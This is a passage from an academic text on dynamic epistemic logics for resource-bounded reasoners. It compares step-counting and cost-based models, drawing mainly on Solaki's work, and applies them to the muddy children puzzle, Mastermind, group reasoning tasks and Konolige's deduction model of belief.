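For child b, ⟨F⟩Km_b is true, as it should be. But it would also be true if she needed a million reasoning steps, so it cannot explain why she has not moved by the father's second request.

### Naming the rules and counting the steps

Rasmussen goes back to named rules and gives each a cost, a whole number that can stand for units of time. In his logic, ⟨R⟩^λ φ means that φ is true after some application of rule R at cost λ. Child b uses disjunctive syllogism (DS), which removes one member from a disjunction. If each use costs 3, her premises give ⟨DS⟩³⟨DS⟩³Km_b, which means she can come to know m_b after two uses, at a total cost of 6. The modeller also chooses which rules an agent has, whereas Duc's axioms, as Rasmussen points out, give every agent a complete set.

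Rasmussen's logic has axioms but no semantics, and one of the axioms is too strong. Suppose an agent knows φ and φ → ψ, and some further formula Δ is true. Under the axiom for modus ponens, she can apply the rule and come to know ψ while Δ stays true. Rasmussen allows Δ to be any formula, so it can be "she does not know ψ", in which case she both knows ψ and does not know it after the inference. Duc's restriction on persistence would remove the problem. Checking the axioms against a class of models would have exposed it, which supports the objection in *The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) that Rasmussen has no principled way to defend his choice of axioms without a semantics.

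Bjerring and Skipper (formerly Rasmussen) model belief, rather than knowledge, using worlds linked by inference steps. Their models contain an impossible world for every incomplete or inconsistent set of formulas, so adding a new conclusion to one of these sets always gives another world. An n-expansion of an impossible world x is an impossible world that keeps everything in x and adds only formulas that follow from x in at most n applications of the rules in R. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so its only n-expansion is itself.

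An agent who reasons for up to n steps replaces each world she considers possible with one of its n-expansions. She usually has a choice, since different inferences lead to different expansions. This gives two operators:

- ⟨n⟩φ is true if φ is true after at least one such replacement;
- [n]φ is true if φ is true after every such replacement.

⟨n⟩Bφ is true exactly when φ follows in at most n steps at every world the agent considers possible. In the previous section's model, child b considers two worlds possible, 010 and an impossible world x that lists her three premises. Let R contain only DS. One step can add m_b ∨ m_c to x, and a second can add m_b, which is already true at 010. So Bm_b and ⟨1⟩Bm_b are false, while ⟨2⟩Bm_b is true.

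The standard closure principles fail here, as in other models with unrestricted impossible worlds. Bjerring and Skipper prove the following replacements:

- if ψ follows from φ₁, …, φₖ in n steps, then (Bφ₁ ∧ … ∧ Bφₖ) → ⟨n⟩Bψ is valid;
- if φ follows from no premises in n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bφ is valid.

Steps also add up. An agent who can reach φ in one step and φ → ψ in two can reach ψ in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, where the last step is modus ponens. Counting steps this way does not make her logically omniscient, as closing her beliefs under single steps would.

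The count can still be too low. Suppose an agent considers only two worlds possible, and both are impossible worlds. One lists p and p → r, and the other lists q and q → r. She believes none of these four formulas, since none is on both lists. But ⟨1⟩Br is true, because one use of modus ponens adds r to each list. She has in effect reasoned by cases and made a separate inference in each, but the two inferences count as one step in the model.

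### Paying for each inference

A number of steps does not explain why a person stops, and it treats all rules as equally hard. The single-agent model in Solaki's dissertation instead makes her pay for each inference. A rule in this model is a particular inference, such as the one from m_b ∨ m_c and ¬m_c to m_b, rather than a general pattern, so that two uses of the same pattern can differ in difficulty. Besides possible and impossible worlds, the model has four ingredients:

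- a list of resources, such as time, memory and attention;
- a cost c(ρ) for each rule ρ, which is a vector with one number for each resource;
- a capacity cp, which is a vector of what the agent has left;
- a set of rules that she has available, meaning that she recognises them as valid and can use them.

In line with Solaki's standard of rationality, no impossible world may contain both a formula and its negation, but less obvious inconsistencies are allowed. When the agent applies ρ, each world that she considers possible changes as follows:

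- a possible world stays as it is;
- an impossible world that lacks one of the premises of ρ also stays as it is;
- an impossible world that contains the premises gains the conclusion;
- if gaining the conclusion would produce a plain contradiction, the world disappears instead.

The update then subtracts c(ρ) from the capacity. Writing M^ρ for the resulting model, the truth clause is:

M, w ⊨ ⟨ρ⟩φ if and only if cp ≥ c(ρ), ρ is available at w, and M^ρ, w ⊨ φ.

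The comparison cp ≥ c(ρ) must hold for every resource separately, so spare time cannot make up for a lack of memory.

Let s be "child b should step forward", and suppose b also knows m_b → s. She needs three inferences to reach s. The resources are time and memory, and her capacity is (6, 5).

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Cost (time, memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, ¬m_a | m_b ∨ m_c | (3, 2) |
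| ρ₂ | m_b ∨ m_c, ¬m_c | m_b | (2, 2) |
| ρ₃ | m_b, m_b → s | s | (1, 2) |

She considers three worlds possible: the actual world, where m_b and s are true, and two impossible worlds. World x lists her three original premises and m_b → s. World y lists the same formulas plus ¬m_b, so in y she is clean. ¬m_b is inconsistent with the rest of the list, but she has not noticed.

| Stage | Capacity | World x | World y | What she newly knows |
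|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 5) | four formulas | the same four and ¬m_b | |
| After ρ₁ | (3, 3) | gains m_b ∨ m_c | gains m_b ∨ m_c | m_b ∨ m_c |
| After ρ₂ | (1, 1) | gains m_b | disappears | m_b |

World y disappears because it contains both premises of ρ₂ together with ¬m_b. World x gains m_b, so b now knows that she is muddy. She has one unit of time left, which is enough for ρ₃, but ρ₃ also takes two units of memory and she has only one. So ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩Km_b is true and ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩⟨ρ₃⟩Ks is false. She knows that she has mud on her forehead but stands still, because she has not concluded that she should step forward.

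In Solaki's version of the puzzle, two children, a and b, are muddy, and b has just answered that she does not know whether she is muddy. Child a knows that b would not have given this answer if a were clean. She must first infer the contrapositive ("if b gives this answer, I am muddy"), which requires (5, 2), where the first number is time. She must then apply modus ponens, which requires (2, 2). If her capacity is (5, 7), the first step uses up all her time, so she cannot take the easier second step and conclude that she is muddy.

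An agent can fail to draw a conclusion because she runs out of resources or because she lacks the rule she needs. Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* adds actions for learning and forgetting a rule, so an agent who lacks modus tollens cannot use it however much capacity she has. Introspection also uses resources in this logic, both in moving from Kφ to KKφ and at each further level.

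Subtracting from an agent's capacity at each inference models time better than memory. Agent b cannot recover time she has used, but she can free memory by writing m_b ∨ m_c on paper and forgetting how she derived it. Inferences in these models can only lower capacity, so the models fit a short task better than a long one with pauses.

### Fast and slow thinking

People form many of their beliefs without reasoning step by step. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Most people have an immediate hunch about whether Paul, who is French, likes red wine, but they have to work out 19 × 26. Solaki, Franz Berto and Sonja Smets built a logic that covers both kinds of thinking, and Solaki's dissertation describes it. The logic ranks possible and impossible worlds by how plausible the agent finds them.

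Fast thinking is an upgrade. When the agent receives the information ψ, all the worlds where ψ is true move above all the others, and the order within each group stays the same. This takes no effort and removes no worlds. Slow thinking takes effort and applies a rule of inference, much as before, except that the agent now has general rules such as modus ponens and chooses where to use them.

The combination can represent a hasty mistake that reasoning corrects. Suppose b feels no mud and jumps to the conclusion that she is clean. The upgrade with ¬m_b puts the impossible world y at the top of her ranking. If she has the resources to apply both ρ₁ and ρ₂, y is removed and the mistake is corrected, but if she can apply only ρ₁, y stays at the top and she goes on believing that she is clean.

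### Paying for information

Getting new information can also take effort, but unlike inference, it removes possible worlds in these models. Before the father speaks, b cannot tell 000 from 010 by reasoning, because both are consistent with everything she knows. She needs new information, such as her father's remark or a look in a mirror.

In Solaki's first version, announcements leave the agent's capacity unchanged. She then defines "effortful" announcements, where taking in the announced sentence ψ uses up c(ψ) of the agent's capacity and is possible only if the agent has that much left. Complicated sentences plausibly use more capacity than simple ones, though Solaki leaves the actual values to future experiments.

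If an agent's capacity limited only how much information she could take in, she would still be logically omniscient. With a limit on inference alone, she takes in whatever anyone tells her but may fail to see what follows. In Solaki's model, both draw on the same capacity, so using it for one leaves less for the other. After the father's remark, b can infer m_b using (5, 4) of her capacity. If looking in the mirror uses only (2, 1), she learns m_b that way with (4, 4) left, which is enough to infer s.

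Solaki's treatment of news has a drawback. An inference adds its conclusion to an impossible world, but an announcement of ψ deletes every impossible world that does not already contain ψ, including those that contain neither ψ nor its negation. The modeller must therefore include impossible worlds that contain ψ before it is announced. Otherwise, only possible worlds remain after the announcement, and the hearer becomes logically omniscient.

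### Is the limit arbitrary?

The logics differ most in what stops an agent from reasoning on.

| Logic | If she knows (or believes) φ and φ → ψ | What stops her |
|---|---|---|
| Duc | ⟨F⟩Kψ | Nothing |
| Rasmussen | ⟨MP⟩^μ Kψ, where μ is the cost of modus ponens | Nothing, since costs add up but there is no budget |
| Bjerring and Skipper | ⟨1⟩Bψ | The number n that the modeller chooses |
| Solaki | ⟨MP⟩Kψ, if the rule is available and affordable | Her remaining capacity |

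Solaki objects to Bjerring and Skipper that there seems to be no important difference between n steps of reasoning and n + 1. The philosopher Mark Jago raises a related worry by comparing a long proof to a row of colour samples that runs gradually from red to orange. Nobody can say which sample is the last red one, and in his view nobody can say at which line of the proof a person's knowledge ends. He concludes that it is never definite that someone fails to know a particular trivial consequence of what she knows.

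Bjerring and Skipper reply by describing an artificial agent that believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. The agent definitely does not believe p₂, a trivial consequence of its beliefs, but it can infer p₂ when someone asks about it. This answers Jago's general claim by showing that a sharp limit is at least coherent, though it does not show that people have one.

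A more serious difficulty is that reasoning steps in Bjerring and Skipper's model do not use up any of the agent's resources. Suppose n is 1 and a questioner asks an agent about each line of a long proof in turn. Each line is one step from what she believes at that point, so she answers "yes" every time and ends up believing the conclusion, however long the proof. If n is supposed to measure her resources, she should run out of them before she reaches the end of a long enough proof.

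Capacity solves that problem, and Solaki says it makes the limit cognitively informed rather than arbitrary. So far this is only partly true because, as she acknowledges, experiments support an ordering of rules by difficulty but not exact numbers. She suggests choosing a measure of complexity, such as the number of atoms or connectives in an inference, and fitting the costs to people's performance. Until someone does this, the exact costs and the capacity are arbitrary choices, as n was. In the example above, b would have stepped forward with a capacity of (6, 6) instead of (6, 5), and nobody has measured either figure in a child.

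Modelling how much time and memory each inference uses is still an improvement on counting steps, because a step count cannot represent two differences that experimenters can look for. Two proofs of the same length can differ in difficulty, and an agent can run out of memory while she still has time.

### Will she find the proof?

Even with the right limit, Bjerring and Skipper's logic can express what an agent believes now and what she could come to believe, but not what she will believe. ⟨n⟩Bφ means only that some sequence of at most n steps leads to φ, not that the agent will take those steps. [n]Bφ is true exactly when Bφ is, because she can spend the n steps inferring nothing new, so the only beliefs she is sure to have afterwards are those she had before. Bjerring and Skipper admit that this makes [n]Bφ somewhat uninteresting.

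Duc's phrase "thinks hard enough" also obscures the difference between being able to reach a conclusion and actually reaching it. ⟨F⟩Kφ requires only that some course of reasoning would lead the agent to know φ, and an agent can think hard while following one that does not.

Bjerring and Skipper's appeal to questions partly explains how an agent finds a conclusion within her reach. If someone asks b whether she is muddy, she knows which conclusion to aim for. If it is one step away and she has only a handful of beliefs, she will probably find the inference. But she does not learn the intermediate steps from the question, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. If ten inferences are open to her at each stage, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, and perhaps only a few reach the answer. A consequence five steps away may therefore be hard to find, even though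 it counts as trivial for an agent with n = 5.

In Solaki's logic, the formula specifies the rules, so ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩Km_b describes what happens if b makes exactly these inferences in this order. It doesn't imply that she will make them, and it doesn't count any effort she spends searching for them. Suppose b starts by joining ¬m_a and ¬m_c into a conjunction, which uses (1, 2) of her resources. She has (5, 3) left, and ρ₁ reduces this to (2, 1). That is too little for ρ₂, so she never finds out that she is muddy. The same model allows both sequences of inferences and does not determine which one she follows.

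These logics are therefore better at ruling conclusions out than at predicting them. If no sequence of rules within the agent's resources leads to φ, she will not reach φ by inference, but if one does, she may or may not reach it. Halpern and Pucella's algorithmic knowledge suggests a way to predict more, since it fixes the procedure that an agent follows. A procedure that determined which inference she tries next, combined with Solaki's measure of the effort each inference takes, would give a single sequence of inferences and the point at which it ends. To apply this to people, one would need to know the order in which they try inferences and how much effort each one takes them.

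## How can one bounded agent work out what another will conclude?

In the muddy children puzzle, a can learn something from b's standing still only if she first judges how far b has reasoned. The logics of inference described so far model one reasoner at a time, so they omit this judgement. In her dissertation, Solaki extends her logic to several agents. Working out what another agent has concluded becomes a reasoning step like any other. It takes time and memory, and an agent may not have enough of them.

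### Inference, introspection and attribution

The extended logic is about belief rather than knowledge, and it has three kinds of rule:

- An inference rule leads from formulas about the facts to another formula about the facts, for example from p ∨ q and ¬p to q.
- An introspective rule adds one level to an agent's beliefs about her own beliefs. With it, an agent j who believes p comes to believe that she believes p, and a further rule takes her to the next level.
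- An attributed rule is an inference rule that one agent ascribes to another. If ρ leads from φ₁, …, φₖ to ψ, then the attributed rule ρ_a leads from B_a φ₁, …, B_a φₖ to B_a ψ.

Suppose b believes that a believes p ∨ q and that a believes ¬p. By using the attributed rule, b comes to believe that a believes q. This step requires reasoning from b but none from a.

Each rule takes its own amount of effort to apply, so inferring q and working out that someone else has inferred q take separate effort. To work out the longer chain that b believes that a believes q, c needs another rule, with B_b B_a in front of each formula. In standard DEL, agents draw all these conclusions immediately and without effort.

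### Models for several agents

As in the single-agent model, some worlds are possible and others are impossible, and each impossible world has a list. Each agent now has her own arrows, which lead from possible worlds to worlds of either kind. No arrows leave an impossible world, because its list already determines what each agent believes there. An agent still believes whatever is true at every world she considers possible.

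Rules, capacities and costs carry over from the single-agent model, but they attach to different parts of the new one:

- each agent has a set of available rules at each possible world, so this set can vary from world to world;
- each agent has one capacity vector, which belongs to the model as a whole;
- each rule has one cost vector, which is the same for everybody.

Agents can therefore differ both in their cognitive resources, such as memory, and in the inference rules they know. A trained logician with an average memory may infer more than someone with an excellent memory who knows few rules. As before, no impossible world lists both a formula and its negation. An inference rule is available at a world only if it does not lead from true premises to a false conclusion there.

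Impossible worlds let a modeller represent one agent's uncertainty about another's reasoning. Let v and v′ be two possible worlds where b has the same premises for m_b. b's arrow from v leads to an impossible world that lists the premises and m_b, while his arrow from v′ leads to one that lists only the premises. So b believes m_b at v but not at v′. If a considers both v and v′ possible, she is unsure whether b has concluded m_b.

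Solaki obtains a complete set of axioms by splitting belief into two conditions. An agent believes φ if φ is true at every possible world she considers and appears on the list of every impossible world she considers. The formulas common to those lists work like an awareness set, and an inference adds one formula to that set.

### Inferences as events

An inference changes a model through an action model, just as a private message does in standard DEL. Since these models contain lists and capacities, an event needs more than a precondition. Solaki adds three components:

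- edge conditions, an idea she adapts from Thomas Bolander, which are formulas attached to the arrows between events and which can block an arrow in the updated model;
- postconditions for lists, which specify the formula that an event adds to an impossible world;
- postconditions for capacities, which specify how much the event subtracts from each agent's capacity.

Each event also has a label with the rule and the agents who use it. The product update treats possible worlds as in standard DEL, with these additions:

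- an impossible world x and an event e form the pair (x, e) unless the reasoner considers x possible and its list contradicts the conclusion of the rule;
- an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) also requires the edge condition between e and f to be true at w;
- the list of (x, e) gains the conclusion if the reasoner considers this pair possible, and otherwise stays as it was;
- each capacity falls by the amount that the event specifies, while the available rules stay the same.

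When agent a draws a conclusion and no other agent notices, the action model has two events, inf and nil. In inf, a applies the rule ρ. The precondition is that she believes the premises, has ρ available and has enough resources to apply it. In nil, nothing happens, and any world satisfies its precondition. When inf takes place, a's arrow leads back to inf and every other agent's arrow leads to nil.

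### Solving a code unnoticed

Solaki's main example is the game Mastermind. Player b has hidden a row of four different colours, and player a guesses the row and receives feedback. Let r₁ mean that slot 1 is red, and so on. From the feedback on her latest guess, a learns that the code contains red (r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₄), that red is not in slot 4 (¬r₄), and that it is not in slot 1 or 2, because she has correctly placed other colours there (¬(r₁ ∨ r₂)). So red is in slot 3, but she has not worked this out yet.

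In the model, b considers only the actual world w possible, where r₃ is true. a considers only an impossible world x, which lists her three clues. Both have a capacity of (10, 4) in time and memory, and both have these two instances of disjunctive syllogism available:

- DS₁ leads from r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₄ and ¬r₄ to r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃;
- DS₂ leads from r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ and ¬(r₁ ∨ r₂) to r₃.

Each costs (2, 2). a applies them in turn, unnoticed.

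| Stage | a's capacity | b's capacity | What a newly believes | What b believes about a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 4) | (10, 4) | | She has only the clues |
| After DS₁ | (8, 2) | (10, 4) | r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ | She has only the clues |
| After DS₂ | (6, 0) | (10, 4) | r₃ | She has only the clues |

After DS₁ the actual world is (w, inf). a's arrow leads from there to (x, inf), whose list now includes r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃. b's arrow leads to (w, nil), and a's arrow leads from that world to (x, nil), which has the old list. DS₂ follows the same pattern, after which a believes r₃, but b, who has known the answer all along, falsely believes that a has not worked it out.

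Under the definitions as written, however, b does notice something. Agent a's capacity belongs to the whole model, so the update lowers it at (w, nil) too, although nothing has happened there. The language can compare capacities with fixed numbers, so it can express that b believes a's capacity is exactly (8, 2), and this is true after DS₁. He believes that a has lost two units of time and two of memory without having inferred anything. Solaki describes nil as producing a copy of the original model, but the copy does not include the original capacities.

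The same pair of events also models introspection. Suppose agent a holds a racist belief p without believing that she does, and everybody she knows can tell that she holds it. Recognising the belief takes (10, 3) of her capacity of (15, 5). This is within her capacity, so she comes to believe that she believes p, with (5, 2) left. The others do not notice that she has found out.

### Keeping up with the other player

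Suppose that b tries to follow a's reasoning before she has made either inference. Agent a still considers only x possible. Agent b considers two worlds possible, the actual world w and an impossible world y. The list of y contains r₃, the statements that a believes each of her three clues, and the statement that a does not believe r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃.

An attribution needs three events. In att, b attributes DS₁ to a. Its precondition is that b believes that a believes the premises, that b has DS₁ available, and that b has enough resources for the attributed rule. The event inf, in which a applies DS₁, and the empty event nil are as before. Agent a does not notice att, so her arrow from att leads to nil. Agent b has arrows from att to both inf and att, but the edge conditions allow his arrows to possible worlds only through inf and his arrows to impossible worlds only through att.

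The division is necessary because the two kinds of world represent a's beliefs differently. At a possible world, a's beliefs depend on her arrows, so she believes the conclusion there only if the world is paired with an event in which she draws it. An impossible world has no arrows. Her beliefs there are lines on the world's list, and att adds the line "a believes r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃".

World y already contains the negation of that line, so it disappears. The only world b now considers possible is (w, inf), where a has applied DS₁. He therefore believes that she believes r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃. Attributing this belief to her uses (3, 4) of his resources and leaves him with (7, 0), while a still has (10, 4).

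b has no memory left with which to attribute DS₂, so he cannot follow a to the end. She could get there herself with the same starting capacity, since her two inferences need exactly the four units of memory that b has spent on one attribution. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how somebody who knows the answer can lose track of a player who is still looking for it.

Solaki proves a general principle behind the example. If ρ leads from φ₁, …, φₖ to ψ, the following is valid, where "b has ρ" means that the rule is available to b:

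(B_b B_a φ₁ ∧ … ∧ B_b B_a φₖ ∧ b has ρ ∧ cp_b ≥ c(ρ_a)) → ⟨att⟩B_b B_a ψ.

There are two kinds of world that b may consider possible after att. If the world is an impossible world, att has added B_a ψ to its list. If it is a possible world, it has the form (v, inf), and the precondition of inf was true at v, so a believed the premises there. Every impossible world that a considers from (v, inf) has gained ψ. The premises are true at every possible world that a considers from (v, inf), so ψ is true at those worlds too. Hence a believes ψ at (v, inf). In both cases B_a ψ is true, so it is true at every world that b considers possible.

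The principle guarantees that b will hold a belief about a, but not that the belief is true, and in the example it is false. From the actual world (w, att), a's arrow leads to (x, nil), where she has only her clues. Before the attribution, b rightly believed that she had not reached r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃, and afterwards he wrongly believes that she has. Even the "impossible" world y was accurate, because every formula on its list is true at w. Solaki presents the attribution as a refinement of b's beliefs that exposes an inconsistency. But in a logic for agents who can miss conclusions, a can consistently believe the premises of DS₁ and not the conclusion. An attribution in this model is better read as b's guess that a will draw the inference promptly.

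The model also gives b a false belief about his own beliefs. In the event inf, a reasons unnoticed, so b's arrows from (w, inf) lead to worlds where she has concluded nothing. Since (w, inf) is the only world b considers possible, he believes that a has drawn the conclusion, but also believes that he believes she hasn't. Solaki wants introspection to fail when it takes too much effort, but here it fails because of the shape of the action model, while b still has resources left. To avoid this, the modeller needs a further event in which a draws the conclusion and b is aware that she has.

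### What bystanders miss

In the standard logic, all agents follow each other's reasoning automatically. Solaki lists three formulas that are not valid in hers, even when the reasoner has everything she needs:

- after a draws a conclusion, b believes that she believes it;
- after a becomes aware of one of her own beliefs, b believes that she is aware of it;
- after b attributes a conclusion to a, a believes that he has done so.

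The examples above are counterexamples to all three for the same reason. A bystander's arrow leads to nil, so he believes he is in a situation where nobody has thought about anything. b can keep up with a only if he makes a new attribution for each of her steps or she tells him.

The modeller chooses to make the bystander mistaken rather than merely unsure. If b's arrows from inf led to both inf and nil, he would be unsure whether a had drawn the conclusion. Solaki does this in her logic of group knowledge, where agents can be ignorant of what others have inferred but cannot know something false about it.

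### Doubts about what the other can do

Whether agent b should attribute an inference to agent a depends on her capacity. This is the same at every possible world, so the formula "a has the resources for ρ" is true at all of them or at none. If b considers only possible worlds, he knows exactly how much time and memory she has. He can be unsure only if he considers an impossible world whose list omits the formula or contains its negation. He can falsely believe that she lacks the resources for ρ only if every world he considers is impossible.

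This limits an extension that Solaki suggests. In an example she takes from Rohit Parikh, a sexist agent underestimates a woman's ability to see what follows from something everyone has observed. Solaki proposes that the modeller could give agents beliefs about capacities, and let one agent attribute an inference to another only if the first thinks the second has the capacity for it. But in the current models, a sexist agent who considers at least one possible world is right about the woman's capacity. He can still be wrong about her rules, since those vary from world to world. Solaki doubts that people have detailed views about each other's capacities. She thinks they have a rough impression of what others can manage, which the action model might represent.

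If capacities could vary between worlds, agents would not need to know any exact figures. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) takes this approach for agents who are perfect reasoners but must pay for information. In its example, three countries want to use a telescope to find out whether p. Country n has 15 units of money, m has 10 and l has 5. The telescope costs 20 to build in m and 30 in n or l, so no country can pay for it alone, but n and m can build it in m for 10 each. Country l does not know whether m has 10 units or 9. When n and m build the telescope, l can rule out 9. It also learns that n and m now know whether p, but does not itself learn whether p is true.

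The update deletes the worlds where the builders lacked the capacity to build, which is reasonable because agent l sees them build. World-dependent capacities would also remove the oddity in the Mastermind game, since agent a could keep her original capacity in the worlds where agent b thinks she has not been reasoning.

Solaki's attribution event deletes worlds in a similar way, but without any such evidence. Its precondition requires b, but not a, to have the rule. Suppose b considers two possible worlds, v and v′. At both, a believes the premises of DS₁, but she has DS₁ available only at v. After the attribution, b's arrows to possible worlds go only through inf, and v′ does not satisfy the precondition of inf. So v′ is deleted, and b believes that a has the rule, although he has learned nothing about her and has only imagined her using it. The same deletion does no harm when a herself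 makes an inference, because her using the rule is good evidence that she has it.

The effect is worse if none of b's possible worlds survives. This happens in the Mastermind example if a's capacity is reduced to (1, 4), which is too little for DS₁. b still satisfies the precondition for attributing DS₁ to her, but w no longer satisfies the precondition of inf, and y disappears as before, so b has no possible worlds left. By the clause for belief, he now believes every formula, including contradictions. The general principle for attribution remains valid in this case only because "a has drawn the conclusion" is among the formulas he believes.

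One remedy is to let b attribute ρ to a only if he believes that she has it and has enough resources to apply it, but then he can't make an attribution while he is in doubt. A more flexible remedy adds a fourth event in which nothing happens. Its precondition is the negation of the precondition of inf, and b's arrows to possible worlds lead to both events. World v is then paired with inf and v′ with the new event, so b is left unsure whether a has drawn the conclusion, as he should be if he is unsure whether she can.

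The muddy children puzzle needs this second remedy. Take again the case where only b is muddy and she is slow to step forward. Child a considers two worlds possible: 010, where a is clean, and 110, where a is muddy. At 110, b would see the mud on a, so a does not believe that b believes ¬m_a and cannot attribute to b an inference from it. Instead, a has to work out the conditional that if a is clean, then b sees two clean faces and can conclude that b is the muddy one.

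The model can represent this thought once it includes the fourth event and no longer requires a to believe that b has the premises. Child a then attributes both inferences to b at 010 and neither at 110. If b stands still, a rules out 010 and wrongly steps forward, just as she would if she took b for a perfect reasoner. If a has too few resources to make both attributions, 010 remains possible for her and she correctly stays where she is.

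### What a group can conclude

Agents who can talk to each other do not have to guess. A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, if φ is true at every world that all its members consider possible. This is usually explained as meaning that the members would know φ if they pooled everything they know and drew the consequences. Both steps take effort, and Solaki assigns each its own amount of effort in a logic that she first presented in *Bounded Multi-agent Reasoning* (2020) and later developed in *Actualizing distributed knowledge in bounded groups* (2023).

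Pooling is an action called resolution, which she takes from the logicians Ågotnes and Wáng. After it, each member considers possible only those worlds that every member considered possible before. Each pays the cost c(G), and people outside the group lose the time but no other resource. When some agents then apply a rule, they pay its full cost and the others again lose only time. (Nothing checks whether the others have that much time, so theirs can fall below zero.)

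Her example is the card selection task with two participants, who both know the rule about vowels and even numbers. a₁ sees the A card and a₂ sees the 7. Pooling costs (1, 1), modus ponens costs (1, 2) and modus tollens, which is available only to a₁, costs (3, 2).

| Step | a₁'s capacity | a₂'s capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 6) | (6, 4) | Each knows one visible side |
| They pool what they know | (5, 5) | (5, 3) | Both know both visible sides |
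| Both apply modus ponens | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | Both know that the A has an even number behind it |
| a₁ applies modus tollens | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | a₁ knows that the 7 has no vowel behind it |
| They pool again | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | a₂ knows this too |

By this stage a₂ could not have applied modus tollens even if she had known the rule, because it takes two units of memory and she has one. Receiving the conclusion from her partner takes only one. Solaki modelled the example on recorded conversations from experiments, in which a single group member often saw that the 7 mattered and told the rest.

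Distributed knowledge is not closed under inference rules in this logic. A group can have distributed knowledge of a rule's premises but not of its conclusion, because the worlds that all members consider possible may include impossible ones. Pooling the members' knowledge also does not produce common knowledge. Afterwards all members know φ, but each needs further reasoning to know that the others know it, and may lack the resources for that reasoning.

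Some distributed knowledge cannot become shared knowledge at any price. Suppose a₂ knows that p is true and that a₁ does not know it. The group then has distributed knowledge of "p, and a₁ does not know p", which, like the announcement about the rain, becomes false as soon as they share it. Solaki therefore uses a more careful principle, where E_G φ means that every member knows φ and ⟨R_G⟩ stands for an affordable resolution:

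D_G⟨R_G⟩φ → ⟨R_G⟩E_G φ.

If the group has distributed knowledge that φ will be true after pooling, then everybody knows φ after pooling. In the selection task, talking about the cards does not change the facts on them, so the difference between φ being true before pooling and being true afterwards does not matter.

Resolution still idealises conversation. In the Shadow-Box experiment, one person sees an object's shadow as a circle, the other sees it from another side as a square, and they must work out together what the object is. In Solaki's model, each person starts with resources of (5, 5). Pooling their observations uses (1, 1), joining them into a conjunction uses (2, 1), and inferring that the object is a cylinder uses another (2, 1), which leaves each person with (0, 2). Real participants find the task harder, partly because they tend to trust their own observation and discount their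 partner's. This cannot happen in the model, because resolution gives each member all the information the others have. The resources it uses depend on who is in the group, not on how much they have to tell each other.

The experiments on group selection tasks also suggest that discussion makes inferences easier, as well as passing on information. Participants raised alternatives that their partners had not considered and challenged each other's answers. Solaki notes that her logic cannot represent this effect, because in it an inference takes an agent the same effort in a group as alone. She suggests that a logic of such discussion would need actions for raising questions.

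## When does an agent misjudge what others have worked out?

In Solaki's logic, an attribution event gives b a belief about a's reasoning whether or not a has done any. To get such beliefs right, b needs to know a's premises, her rules, how fast she applies them, how much she can hold in memory and which inference she tries next. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied these requirements since the 1970s, mostly outside DEL, because a program has to predict the people and other programs it deals with.

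An agent can overestimate or underestimate how much another has inferred. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, the computer scientist Kurt Konolige gives an example of overestimation. Before a game of chess, an artificial agent learns that its opponent knows the rules. Because chess is finite, the rules determine whether White has a forced win, so the agent concludes that its opponent knows whether White has one. The opponent reasons the same way about its own knowledge and reaches the same conclusion, although it could never carry out the computation.

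An agent can underestimate how much others have inferred. Suppose a manager tells a colleague that the bonus went to Carla or Dev, and a week later mentions that Dev did not get it. If the manager thinks the colleague never combines two remarks, she believes he doesn't know that Carla got the bonus, when he already does.

An agent can misjudge another's premises before it considers any inference. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, point out that in standard models a program knows whatever is true in every state of the system that fits the contents of its memory. If only one state fits, and only one state can follow it, the program counts as knowing what will happen next, though nothing in its memory represents this. They instead translate the contents of memory directly into beliefs. If the location for a temperature sensor holds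 the value 20, the program believes that it is 20 degrees outside. A program whose sensor fails may have no belief about the temperature, and one with two sensors may have contradictory beliefs. This method identifies a program's premises if its memory can be inspected, but not what the program will infer from them.

### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, a thesis that became a book in 1986, represents an agent by what she starts with and what she can do with it. A deduction structure is a pair d = (Δ, R), where Δ is a base set of sentences and R is a set of inference rules. The agent believes whatever the rules can derive from the base set:

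bel(d) = {φ : Δ ⊢_R φ}.

The rule set R need not be complete. If child b's base set is m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, ¬m_a and ¬m_c, and R contains disjunctive syllogism, she believes m_b. If R is empty, she believes only the three premises.

Agents model each other in the same way. Agent a's base set can contain sentences such as "b believes φ" (B_b φ), and a has her own idea of b's rules. R_b is the set of rules b actually uses, and R_ab is the set a thinks he uses. Agent a may infer B_b ψ from B_b φ₁, …, B_b φₖ if ψ is derivable from φ₁, …, φₖ by the rules in R_ab. Longer subscripts work the same way, so R_cba is the set of rules that c thinks b thinks a uses.

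Suppose a knows b's base set exactly. If R_ab contains only rules that b has, she never overestimates what he has worked out, though she may underestimate it. If R_ab contains all of b's rules, she never underestimates what he has worked out. She can therefore avoid one of the two mistakes without knowing exactly which rules b has.

An agent may not need to describe another agent's rules if her mind works like his, because she can run her own reasoning on his premises. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) leave open how agents reason and prove that such a simulation gives sound conclusions about another agent's beliefs if the reasoning mechanism meets certain constraints. Some constraint is unavoidable because one agent rarely knows everything another believes. In the suppression task, for example, people withdraw a conclusion when they hear an extra premise. An observer who didn't know they had heard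 it would simulate their reasoning accurately but wrongly infer that they still accepted the conclusion.

### The man who was not so wise

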